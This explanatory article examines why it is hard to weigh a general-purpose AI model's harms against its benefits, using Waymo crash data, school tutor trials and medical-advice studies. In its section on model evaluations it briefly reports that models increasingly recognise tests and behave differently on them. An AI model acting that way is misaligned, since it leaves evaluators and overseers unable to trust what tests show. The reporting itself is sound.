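# Quantifying AI risk in the abstract and in context: why it is hard to say whether a general-purpose model does more harm than good

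## What a harm and benefit assessment needs, and what a general-purpose model lacks

A general-purpose AI model has no single intended task, and people use or adapt it for many purposes. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. One such model can draft a letter, explain algebra, write software, comment on a rash and help a scammer with an email. Judging whether it does more harm than good therefore means assessing a very large number of activities. The answer for each activity depends on who is using the model, what they would have done without it, and which safeguards (measures inside or around the model that lower the chance of harm) are in place.

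Researchers and regulators weigh a model's harms against its benefits in two ways. An aggregate assessment gives one judgement across all the model's uses. A context-specific assessment covers one deployment, meaning the model in a particular product, with particular users, instructions, tools and safeguards. A government deciding whether to allow a model on the market at all would like an aggregate assessment, but most of the evidence is context-specific.

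Governments often have to decide before they have good evidence. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people open to serious harm. It is easiest to see what a good assessment involves when an AI system has only one job.

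### Driverless cars

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes a running comparison between its cars and human drivers. Through June 2026, the cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over that distance. The reduction was 95% for crashes that caused a serious injury or a death.

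The calculation has four ingredients. The first is a defined task, which is driving from one place to another on public streets. The second is a count of exposure. Exposure means how often, and for whom, a hazard meets the conditions in which it can do harm, and the company counts it in miles. The third is a comparator, which is what would have happened, or what people would have used, without the technology. Here it is a car with a human driver. The fourth is a measure of harm. The company counts crashes in which somebody reports an injury, whoever was at fault, and most people would accept that measure.

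The comparator, in this case the crash rate of human drivers, takes the most work to establish. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, matched the human figures to the vehicle types, road types and locations of Waymo's service. Waymo also weights the human crash rate by the share of its own miles in each part of a city, because dense districts have more crashes. These choices affect the result a good deal. In San Francisco, Waymo's injury crash rate is 0.67 per million miles, which is 90% below the human rate for that city (6.71) but would be only about 66% below the human rate for Phoenix (1.95).

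It is also hard to count harm the same way for automated cars and human drivers. Companies with automated cars must report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury, while human drivers often don't report theirs. Waymo therefore raises the human figure to account for the injury crashes that are never reported to the police, which are 32% of the total by a federal estimate. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

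Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, dealt with the reporting problem differently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written accounts of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. The answer was yes or maybe for about 22% of them. By that test, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. For crashes with injuries, the rate was 81% lower. The check is not fully independent, since the mileage figures came from Waymo, and the judgement about what a reasonable person would report is subjective. Even so, the injury result is very close to Waymo's own, which came from a method with different weaknesses.

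The overall figure combines results that vary widely between cities. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two Waymo crashes, so it means very little. In San Francisco, the reduction was much larger for crashes with injuries (about 76%), so the estimated benefit there depends on whether one counts all crashes or only those with injuries.

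The human baseline is also open to argument, because the drivers in both comparisons include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. As Teoh and colleagues point out, this measures the cars against how people actually drive, not how well a person could drive, and both are legitimate questions. Also, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so there was nobody inside to hurt, which can be seen as a bias in the statistics or as a real benefit of the technology. A rate per mile also leaves out any extra driving that robotaxis cause. But at 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, the fleet would have to drive more than five times the miles it replaces before the total number of such crashes went up, so extra driving does not seem enough to overturn the result.

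### What 271 million miles leave open

The record is still too short to assess deaths. *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a November 2026 release from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), puts the US death rate at 1.02 per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026. NHTSA (2026) estimated 1.10 for all of 2025. This baseline also varies by source. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the nonprofit National Safety Council (NSC), gives 1.12 for the same six months.

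At any of these rates, we would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. If deaths occur independently, a fleet as dangerous as the average American vehicle would drive that distance with no deaths about one time in twenty, and with no more than one death about one time in five. Waymo advises against using a national average because crash rates vary so much by place. The figures that Teoh and colleagues collected for human drivers on city streets, excluding freeways, suggest roughly six involvements in fatal crashes over the same distance, which is still a small number. (An involvement is one vehicle in a fatal crash, so this is not a count of deaths.) Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category, saying it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison.

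The comparison also covers only surface streets, because the company has driven few miles on freeways. This raises a question of external validity, which is how far a result from one setting holds in others. The question became practical in November 2026, as *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) describes. Three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California, and another car, in a separate incident, tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year.

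Waymo told Fortune that the recent incidents involved no collisions and no injuries, so a count of crashes would not have included them. The regulator's position is compatible with the company's, because the regulator was judging what the cars might do on a road with fast traffic and road workers, while the company's statistics covered what the cars had done on slower roads.

A similar difficulty is that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so old miles may not describe today's cars, as MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Sataua. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, partly because splitting them up would leave too few crashes in each group for a firm result. Recent miles make up a growing share of the total, which makes the pooled data more representative of the current cars. In general, evaluators have less data when they specify more exactly what they are testing.

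A lower crash rate does not show that the cars are safe enough. Waymo assesses that separately before each release with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a defined environment. Reimer thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", which seems a fair description of what the evidence supports.

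### Hazard, risk and two kinds of test

Safety engineers distinguish between a hazard and a risk. A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a wrong dosage rate in a syringe pump or a language model's skill at finding flaws in software. Risk is the chance of a harm combined with its severity, given the exposure, so the same hazard can carry very different risks in different settings. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its makers need to limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people most at risk are the maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

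The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes between model safety evaluations, which examine only a model's outputs, and contextual safety evaluations, which examine how the model affects what people do and the systems around them. For tax advice, a model evaluation would ask the model a thousand questions about tax law and mark the answers. A contextual evaluation would give the model to some taxpayers and not to others, then compare their returns. A model could score well on the first test without improving people's returns in the second, for instance because they ask badly worded questions, ignore the answers or already have a competent accountant.

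Model evaluations are fairly inexpensive, anyone with access can repeat them, and they allow comparisons between models and over time. Their main weakness is that a score may not reflect a model's real-world effects. CSET explains that a test may show that a model can supply information without showing how easy that information is to find elsewhere, or whether it changes what anyone can do. Developers may also train a model, deliberately or accidentally, on the questions later used to evaluate it. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise some tasks as tests and behave differently on them than in ordinary use.

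Contextual evaluations come closer to what people want to know, but they involve people, who vary in expertise, effort and mood. This makes it hard to establish what caused a result or to compare studies. Many also measure the harm only indirectly. Evaluators worried about an attack will not carry one out, so they measure a proxy, such as the time volunteers need to draw up a plan. Bengio and colleagues describe field-testing, in which evaluators study a system in its real operating environment, as a complement to tests of the model. Waymo's crash statistics are similar to the results of a very long field test.

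McDermid and colleagues call the older engineering practice of judging a product in its context of use "downstream", and the newer work on the general capabilities of AI models "upstream". They note that a capability such as acting autonomously could be harmless when used to make pictures of cats, and valuable when used to search for signs of cancer. On the downstream view, assessing benefit or risk requires knowing the application.

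Tests of a model's outputs can sometimes support a conclusion about risk without information about how the model is used, although for most uses they cannot. If a model cannot perform a dangerous task in any realistic setting, even with expert help and good tools, it matters little who has access to it or why. Some developers' safety arguments take this form. The argument no longer works once the model can do the task, because the risk then depends on exposure, safeguards and the comparator, none of which a test score measures.

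### Adding up the uses

In principle one could combine the results for every use of a model into a single figure. The aggregate is a weighted sum:

net value = sum over uses of (share of use × (benefit − harm))

The share of a use is the number of occasions on which people turn to the model for that purpose, as a fraction of all the occasions on which they use it. Benefit and harm are averages per occasion, both relative to the comparator for that use. Waymo's human benchmark is also a weighted sum. It weights the crash rate in each part of a city by the miles that Waymo's cars drive there.

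An invented example with only three kinds of use shows how the sum behaves. The units are arbitrary.

| Kind of use | Value of each use | Share at first | Contribution | Share after a small change | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1 | 90% | +0.900 | 90% | +0.900 |
| Mildly harmful | −2 | 9.9% | −0.198 | 9.85% | −0.197 |
| Rare and very harmful | −500 | 0.1% | −0.500 | 0.15% | −0.750 |
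| Total | | 100% | +0.202 | 100% | −0.047 |

At first the model is worth +0.202 per use. If five uses in every 10,000 move from the mildly harmful group to the very harmful one, its value falls to −0.047 per use, even though nine uses in ten are as helpful as before. The value becomes negative when the share of very harmful uses passes about 0.14%, so anyone judging whether this model does more good than harm has to know that share to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

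That kind of precision is hard to reach, mainly because harmful uses are hard to identify. People who intend harm have reason to disguise it, and the harm usually happens later and somewhere else, where the company running the model cannot see it. Even an evaluator who classified every use correctly would need a large sample. In 10,000 uses drawn at random, the evaluator should expect about 10 very harmful uses in the first case and about 15 in the second, but chance moves such counts up or down by three or four, so a count of 12 would fit either case. A sample of 100,000 would be large enough to tell them apart, and a company with millions of conversations a day could easily draw one.

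Even a perfect classifier would not be enough to assess rarer and larger harms. If one use in a million does a million units of damage, it lowers the average by one unit, which is more than all the helpful uses add in this example. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need about three million uses without a case. Waymo's fatalities present the same difficulty, but road deaths have a known human rate to start from, and a kind of disaster that has not yet happened does not.

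The shares also do not exist before release. Waymo's cars record every mile, and engineers know in advance which streets a taxi service will cover, but a model's developer must decide whether to release it before the public has used it. That decision then alters the shares. Bengio and colleagues observe that the choice of how to release a model (to a small group first, through a controlled online service, or under a licence that forbids certain applications) can substantially change exposure. Price and publicity presumably matter too. The capability under assessment also matters, because a model that is unusually good at writing malicious code will attract people who want malicious code. It is therefore not safe to apply the shares observed for an old model to a new one.

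Whether a safeguard is worth having depends on how common very harmful uses are. Suppose a filter stops half of the very harmful uses in the example but also refuses one in ten of the helpful ones. If very harmful uses make up 0.1% of the total, the filter prevents 0.25 units of harm per attempted use and loses 0.09 units of benefit, so it is well worth having. If very harmful uses make up only 0.01%, the filter prevents 0.025 units of harm and still loses 0.09 units of benefit, so the model is better without it. A developer choosing a filter before release has to guess which case applies.

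A general-purpose model also needs a different comparator for each use, and often for each user, whereas an assessment of Waymo needs only one, although getting that one right takes work. If a model makes a serious mistake in one of every fifty translations, it is worse than the alternative for a patient whose hospital would otherwise have called an interpreter, but probably much better for a patient who would have had no one to translate. For harmful uses, the comparator is whatever else the person could have used. This is the idea behind marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Comparators also change over time. Once most people have access to an AI model, the alternative to a new one is usually another model, so both the benefits and the harms of the new one may look smaller.

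The last problem is that harms and benefits come in different units. Waymo compares crashes with crashes, so it does not have to say how many convenient rides make up for one injury, and its main count gives a bruise and a fractured skull equal weight. The uses of a language model produce saved hours, exam marks, stolen money, bad medical decisions and, conceivably, deaths. To put all of these on one scale, somebody has to decide what each is worth. In the example, the rare use counts as −500. Someone who valued it at −750 would get a total of about −0.05 from the original shares, even if they agreed with everyone else about the facts. Gains and losses also fall on different people, which a sum of averages does not show.

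A context-specific assessment avoids much of this. When the product, users and safeguards are fixed, assessors can count exposure, choose one comparator and often agree on one measure of harm, as Waymo can. But a result from one deployment may not hold in another. McDermid and colleagues describe a modest version of this problem in car manufacturing, where some standards allow engineers to analyse a component without knowing which vehicle it will go into. One of the three advised on a flat electric motor that might sit at each wheel, on the rear axle alone, or on the rear axle with one more at each front wheel. Covering every possible arrangement was more complex than analysing an actual design. Nobody can list all the possible deployments of a language model in the same way, so anyone aggregating results from individual deployments has to choose which ones to study, and that choice will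 influence the answer.

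## One model in two school tutors

Schools provide an unusually clear comparison between two deployments of one model. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the journal PNAS in 2025) describes a field experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a large high school in Turkey. The researchers built two maths tutors on OpenAI's GPT-4 and compared both with ordinary study from books.

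About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part in autumn 2023. Each had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's maths. In each session, the teacher went over a topic at the board, pupils worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam alone, with books and laptops closed. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The practice and the exam both counted towards the final grade, so pupils had a reason to try in each.

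The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to three groups, which differed only during practice. The control group had its textbook and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT, and a third had GPT Tutor, which looked the same but gave hints. Graduate students from two Turkish universities marked the papers, so teachers' expectations of their own pupils could not affect the scores.

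The two products differed in the instructions that GPT-4 received with each problem. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives both sets for one problem, finding the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. GPT Base's instructions were to help the pupil through the problem and follow the pupil's requests carefully. GPT Tutor's instructions included the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers. The model was to ask for the pupil's own work first, start with very small hints and never give the full solution. A pupil who had not started would get a question about the slopes of parallel lines.

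### Practice scores and exam scores

| | Control group's average (out of 1) | Effect of GPT Base | Effect of GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with the tutor available | 0.284 | +0.137 (+48%) | +0.361 (+127%) |
| Exam, without help | 0.321 | −0.054 (−17%) | −0.004 (−1%) |

The percentages are relative to the control group, which averaged 32 points out of 100 on the exam. GPT Base lowered that average by about five points. The standard error implies a loss of between 3% and 30%, so it is much clearer that GPT Base lowered scores than by how much. For GPT Tutor, the same calculation gives a range from a 9% loss to a 7% gain. "About no change" is therefore a fair summary, and the better of the two tutors did not detectably improve scores compared with a textbook.

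The result seems more likely to come from pupils copying GPT Base's solutions than from its errors. Their most common message was "What is the answer?", and Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used GPT Base mainly as a "crutch" and copied its solutions without working through them. GPT Base was often wrong. When the researchers asked it ten times for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. But where its reasoning was wrong more often, pupils did worse on the practice problem and, as far as the data show, no worse on the matching exam problem. Still, GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways (it had the correct solutions and instructions not to reveal them), and the experiment did not test these separately.

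Both tutors used GPT-4 at the same school, and pupils took the same exams, but the tutors affected exam scores differently. We therefore cannot say whether GPT-4 helps pupils learn maths without specifying the tutor. At this school, pupils who used GPT Base did worse on the exam than they would have with only books and notes, while those who used GPT Tutor did about the same.

Even a single product can look helpful or harmful depending on which outcome is measured. GPT Base raised pupils' scores in practice, when they had the tutor, but lowered their scores in the exam they later took without it. An accountant who will always have the software might reasonably care more about performance with it, but a school that teaches maths mostly wants pupils to manage without it. A company selling GPT Base could truthfully advertise a 48% improvement if it had only tested pupils during practice.

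Asking the pupils would not have revealed the problem either. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam when they had not. Pupils took the exam straight after practising, so it cannot show what they remembered a month later.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and current ones rarely get school maths wrong. On problems that GPT Base always got right, the estimated gain in practice was 0.36, about the same as GPT Tutor's, so practice scores might not distinguish between the two products if they used a more accurate model. The estimated exam effect on those problems was −0.035 (standard error 0.027), which is too imprecise to show whether the harm would remain. The experiment's percentages are therefore a poor guide to today's tutors, and it is now useful mainly for its structure.

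### Later trials of AI tutors

The Turkish school was fairly privileged. Both parents had a degree in 77% of the pupils' families, and 62% of the pupils had private tutoring. *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Vanzo, 2025) reports a smaller randomised trial in four high-school classes, in which some pupils had sessions with GPT-4 instead of traditional homework. Those pupils learned no less than the others, and one group learned significantly more.

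Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed the research on AI in American schools in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (kindergarten to the end of high school), published on November 10, 2026. Of the 1,686 papers in their repository at the end of June 2026, only 52 met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. Of the 868 papers added for this edition, 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments, which compare groups without random assignment, but only 32 met the standard. Much of the research on students is about university students, and only five of the studies of student-facing tools took place in American schools.

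In the review's previous edition, published in March, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) judged that tools with teaching guardrails, such as step-by-step reasoning in place of direct answers, showed more promise than general-purpose ones. Newer trials make that less certain. Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5, either as an immediate answer with an explanation or as encouragement and hints before the answer. The students who got immediate answers scored higher on a later test. In Germany, Fütterer and colleagues found that 241 pupils in grades 7 to 9 learned about as much from standard ChatGPT as from a chatbot with added prompts about learning strategies.

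These trials contradict the Turkish one less directly than it may seem, because adults doing an online task are very different from teenagers in a maths lesson, and a correct answer with an explanation is more useful than a bare answer that is wrong half the time. Walker and colleagues also point out that GPT Tutor relied on guidance from teachers, whereas the hints in the American trial came from AI. Still, the trials are evidence against a general rule that hints are better than answers.

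Comparisons with ordinary teaching are also mixed. Oreopoulos and colleagues added an AI tutor to a maths platform for 6,997 pupils in grades 6 to 8 at 20 American schools. Pupils with the tutor worked more slowly, completed fewer questions and did no better overall on a later test. The tutor did improve results on one of the practised items when the platform required three correct answers in a row before moving on. In Sierra Leone, a trial by Google and Fab AI with 1,423 pupils in grades 7 and 8 found a gain in maths of 0.26 standard deviations, slightly larger than the loss of about 0.2 among pupils in Turkey who used GPT Base. The pupils in Sierra Leone worked in pairs on objectives set by their teachers, with class discussions. The gain came from this whole way of teaching, and the chatbot might have done much less on its own.

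A trial in Taiwan kept even more the same between groups than the Turkish trial did. Chung and colleagues gave 770 high-school students the same GPT-4o tutor for a five-month programming course and varied only how the practice problems were ordered. Students for whom the order adapted to their behaviour scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an unassisted test than those who had a fixed order. The effect also depended on the course around the tutor, so even "does this tutor help?" was not quite specific enough.

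Researchers can average such results, but it is hard to say what the average describes. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 meta-analyses of research on AI in education. All 39 had reached positive conclusions, and the audit found serious flaws in them. Even a flawless meta-analysis would produce a weighted average of whichever deployments researchers happened to study.

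### AI that explains and AI that does the work

Walker and colleagues distinguish between using AI to support learning, such as explaining new material or guiding practice, and using it to produce work, such as an essay or homework answers. They find that the first use appears better for learning, although neither improves it consistently.

Some evidence against having AI produce the work covers a longer period than the Turkish exam did. Barcaui asked 85 Brazilian business students to prepare a presentation using either ChatGPT or traditional resources. The ChatGPT group reported spending 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 for the other group, but scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Here too, whether ChatGPT helped depends on whether one measures time or test scores.

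Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million interactions on ALEKS, an online maths platform. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on text problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. On supervised questions, their odds of answering a text problem correctly fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. A student who would otherwise have got 80% right would get about 75%. The researchers did not observe who used a chatbot, so they inferred the link to AI from the timing and the type of problem.

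By contrast, when Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay about it, those with AI knew more about the topic, both immediately and a week later. The gains lasted better among students who mostly asked for explanations than among those who mostly had the AI draft text. However, students chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations may have been more diligent to begin with, so Walker and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory.

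The difficulty for a school is that one chatbot supports both kinds of use, and a pupil can switch between them from one homework problem to the next. Most pupils used GPT Base to get solutions, even though it had instructions to tutor and a teacher and another member of staff were in the room.

### The school bans of September 2026

On September 2, 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States each announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI. New York City's covers nearly 600,000 pupils, from age two to 8th grade (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*). It makes exceptions for pupils with disabilities and those learning English, and allows up to 50,000 high-school students to try five approved tools. Los Angeles stopped all its roughly 378,000 students from using generative AI on district devices (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's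 Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Before that, students aged 13 and over who had completed a course on digital citizenship could use approved tools, a district spokesperson told K-12 Dive.

New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, told a press conference that he had "yet to see a study" showing benefits in elementary and middle school, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit (transcript, NYC Mayor's Office). That exception covers Google's trial in Sierra Leone. It is less clear whether it covers two studies in the Stanford review in which American sixth-graders who used Coursemojo, a reading and writing tool, scored higher on state tests. His scepticism is still reasonable, because neither study assigned pupils at random and the large American trial of a maths tutor found no overall gain.

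The best argument for a blanket rule is that a district cannot make the distinctions the research depends on. It cannot see whether a pupil wants an explanation or an answer, and it often doesn't know whether a product teaches anything. New York City Public Schools reviews software for privacy and security but is still building the capacity to judge whether it improves instruction. In March the city proposed leaving most decisions about pupils' use to individual teachers, but it shelved the draft after parents protested. The Turkish results also suggest that pupils may lose little from a year's delay, because even those who used the tutor with safeguards did no better than those who used books. They would lose more if the Sierra Leone gain carried over to American schools.

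Campaigners and academics quoted in Klein's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) add that a ban may push companies to remove harmful features and gives districts time to work out what a safe product would look like. One of them, Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University, would still prefer rules set by schools or communities, because large districts serve people with very different needs.

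A ban is also hard to enforce. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Klein that generative AI is now part of so many products that it is hard to separate. Google's search page shows AI summaries by default, and the Los Angeles school district has simply told students not to interact with them. LAist reported that the district cannot stop students from using AI for schoolwork on their own devices unless they sign in with a district account.

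This may be the most serious objection, because the rule is strongest at school, where a district could have insisted on something like GPT Tutor, and weakest at home, where pupils can use a plain chatbot. In a realistic comparison, a ban therefore means no AI at school and unsupervised AI for homework, a combination that none of the trials above tested. New York's high-school pilots avoid part of the problem. One of the tools, a maths coach called Edia, prompts students to explain their reasoning, and students may use it for 20 minutes a week in class but never for homework.

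New York's teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, which can also affect pupils. In a Turkish trial with 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils, described in the Stanford review, Sungu and colleagues gave some teachers a GPT-4o assistant. Those teachers' pupils became less motivated and less confident. Exam scores did not change on average, but they fell among pupils of lower-performing teachers.

New York expects recommendations from an advisory group in April 2027, and the school system is preparing a "limited evaluation plan" for the pilots. High schools have to apply to take part, and applicants will probably differ from other schools. Unless the city chooses among the applicants at random, it will have trouble separating a tool's effect from existing differences between schools.

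## Health and personal advice: the same answer for different people

In the Turkish school, two products built on the same model had different effects. Even the same answer to a personal question can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. A chatbot's sensible general advice on how to start fasting to lose weight might suit a healthy adult but harm someone who takes insulin, whose blood sugar could fall too low.

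Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tried to measure how much the user's circumstances matter. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 48 questions about health and personal finance, modelled on requests for advice on Reddit. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to. The researchers kept 72 profiles, nine for each of eight themes.

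OpenAI's o3, an AI model, scored the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for the person in a profile. In both cases it had to consider how likely and how severe any harm would be, and whether the answer contained adequate warnings.

For a generic user, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". They scored 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability. For those with medium vulnerability, the financial advice scored about the same, but the health advice fell to 4. For highly vulnerable users, the score was about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for both subjects and all three models. Rating the answers without considering who the user was therefore worked fairly well for users with low vulnerability but overestimated safety for highly vulnerable ones.

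Real users might close this gap by describing themselves. To test that, Kempermann and colleagues asked 100 regular chatbot users per theme which of 14 personal details they would be most likely to mention, and asked ten professionals per theme which details mattered most for safe advice. They then added one, three or five of these details to each question and collected new answers. The scores for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the context-blind rating. The users' and professionals' rankings produced no significant difference in scores, because the two groups mostly chose the same details. On health, their top fives had 4.5 items in common on average. This suggests that people would, by their own account, mention the relevant details, but five details still leave out much of a person's circumstances.

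These scores are weaker evidence than they may look, because nobody checked o3's judgements against those of human experts. The direction of the result is also partly to be expected, because an evaluator who knows that a user is poor, ill and isolated can think of more ways for things to go wrong, however good the advice is. The experiment scored only single answers, but some harms, including those to people in mental distress, can build up over a long conversation. It shows that a safety rating depends on the assumed user, but it can't show how many people would come to harm, since nobody acted on the advice.

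### Diagnosis in simulated cases

The most impressive medical results come from tests in which no patient or doctor uses the AI. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that act like a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests and discuss the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports results from a study published in *Science* on October 22. The system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians, and scored 80% on a separate set of emergency department cases.

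The physicians worked alone with reference materials. As Dmytro Syzov (2026) notes in *Microsoft says its AI outperforms doctors' diagnosis in complex cases*, a Ukrainian news report, such hard cases normally go to specialists or teams, whom Microsoft did not test. The system's advantage depends a good deal on whom it is compared with. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) reported that an earlier version diagnosed up to 85% of the journal's cases, more than four times the physicians' rate. Those physicians scored 19.9% without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. The system's score has hardly changed since, but its advantage has shrunk from more than fourfold to a little over twofold. The two studies may differ in other ways, so access to reference materials might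 not explain all of the change.

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study closer to medical practice, in which researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave an OpenAI model the records of actual emergency patients. The model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis. In one case, it correctly suspected that a history of lupus explained a patient's symptoms. But the hospital had already treated these patients, so the model's answers did not affect their care.

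Microsoft's simulation did not establish patient outcomes either, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out, and the company plans a hospital study. Both tests are strong evidence that AI can work out a diagnosis from good information, but they do not show whether a patient at home would supply that information or what a doctor would do with the answer.

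### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues (Nature Medicine, February 2026), reports a randomised experiment on what happens when ordinary people use a model. Each of the 1,298 participants, all in the UK, read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and imagined being the patient. They named the conditions they thought relevant and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

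Three groups had a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios without any participant. The table shows the share of cases with at least one relevant condition at each stage, from the model alone to the participant's answer.

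| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people with a chatbot, which implies a success rate of roughly 45% without one. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do. About 43% of all these choices were right, whereas the models alone had averaged 56%.

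The share fell by 18 to 32 percentage points from the first row to the second, when participants had to describe the problem themselves. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

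In the remaining failures, the model mentioned the right condition but the participant did not list it. A chatbot suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct. Participants listed 1.3, of which 39% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking the correct suggestions. A doctor with the same list could have ruled out some of the wrong ones.

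The participants were not ill, and they received £2.25 for taking part. A person in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic. The models are also old, since the experiment ran from August to October 2024. Current models are much better at medicine, and the right follow-up questions from a model could recover many of the missing details. Bean and colleagues think it unclear whether better medical knowledge will help real users or only widen the gap between how well a model does alone and how well it does with a person. Their experiment is good evidence that this gap can be very large, but a poor guide to how large it is now.

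### Clinicians in Nairobi

GPT-4o did better in a different deployment. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, where patients usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship. The clinics' software, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's work. Whenever the clinician finishes part of a patient's record, the software automatically sends the record to the model and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge, but the clinician still makes the decision.

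Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly assigned clinicians at each clinic to work with or without the tool, and 57 of the 106 in the study had it. A panel of 108 physicians who did not know about the tool checked the records of 5,666 visits for errors.

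During the main part of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The reported effects imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%.

These reductions depended on Penda's work with clinicians as well as on the software. In the first month, the reductions were only 6% and 4%, and neither was clearly different from zero. Penda made the tool faster during that month, then appointed a champion at each clinic, coached clinicians individually and showed them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%. A clinic that bought the same software but skipped this work might get a result closer to the first month's.

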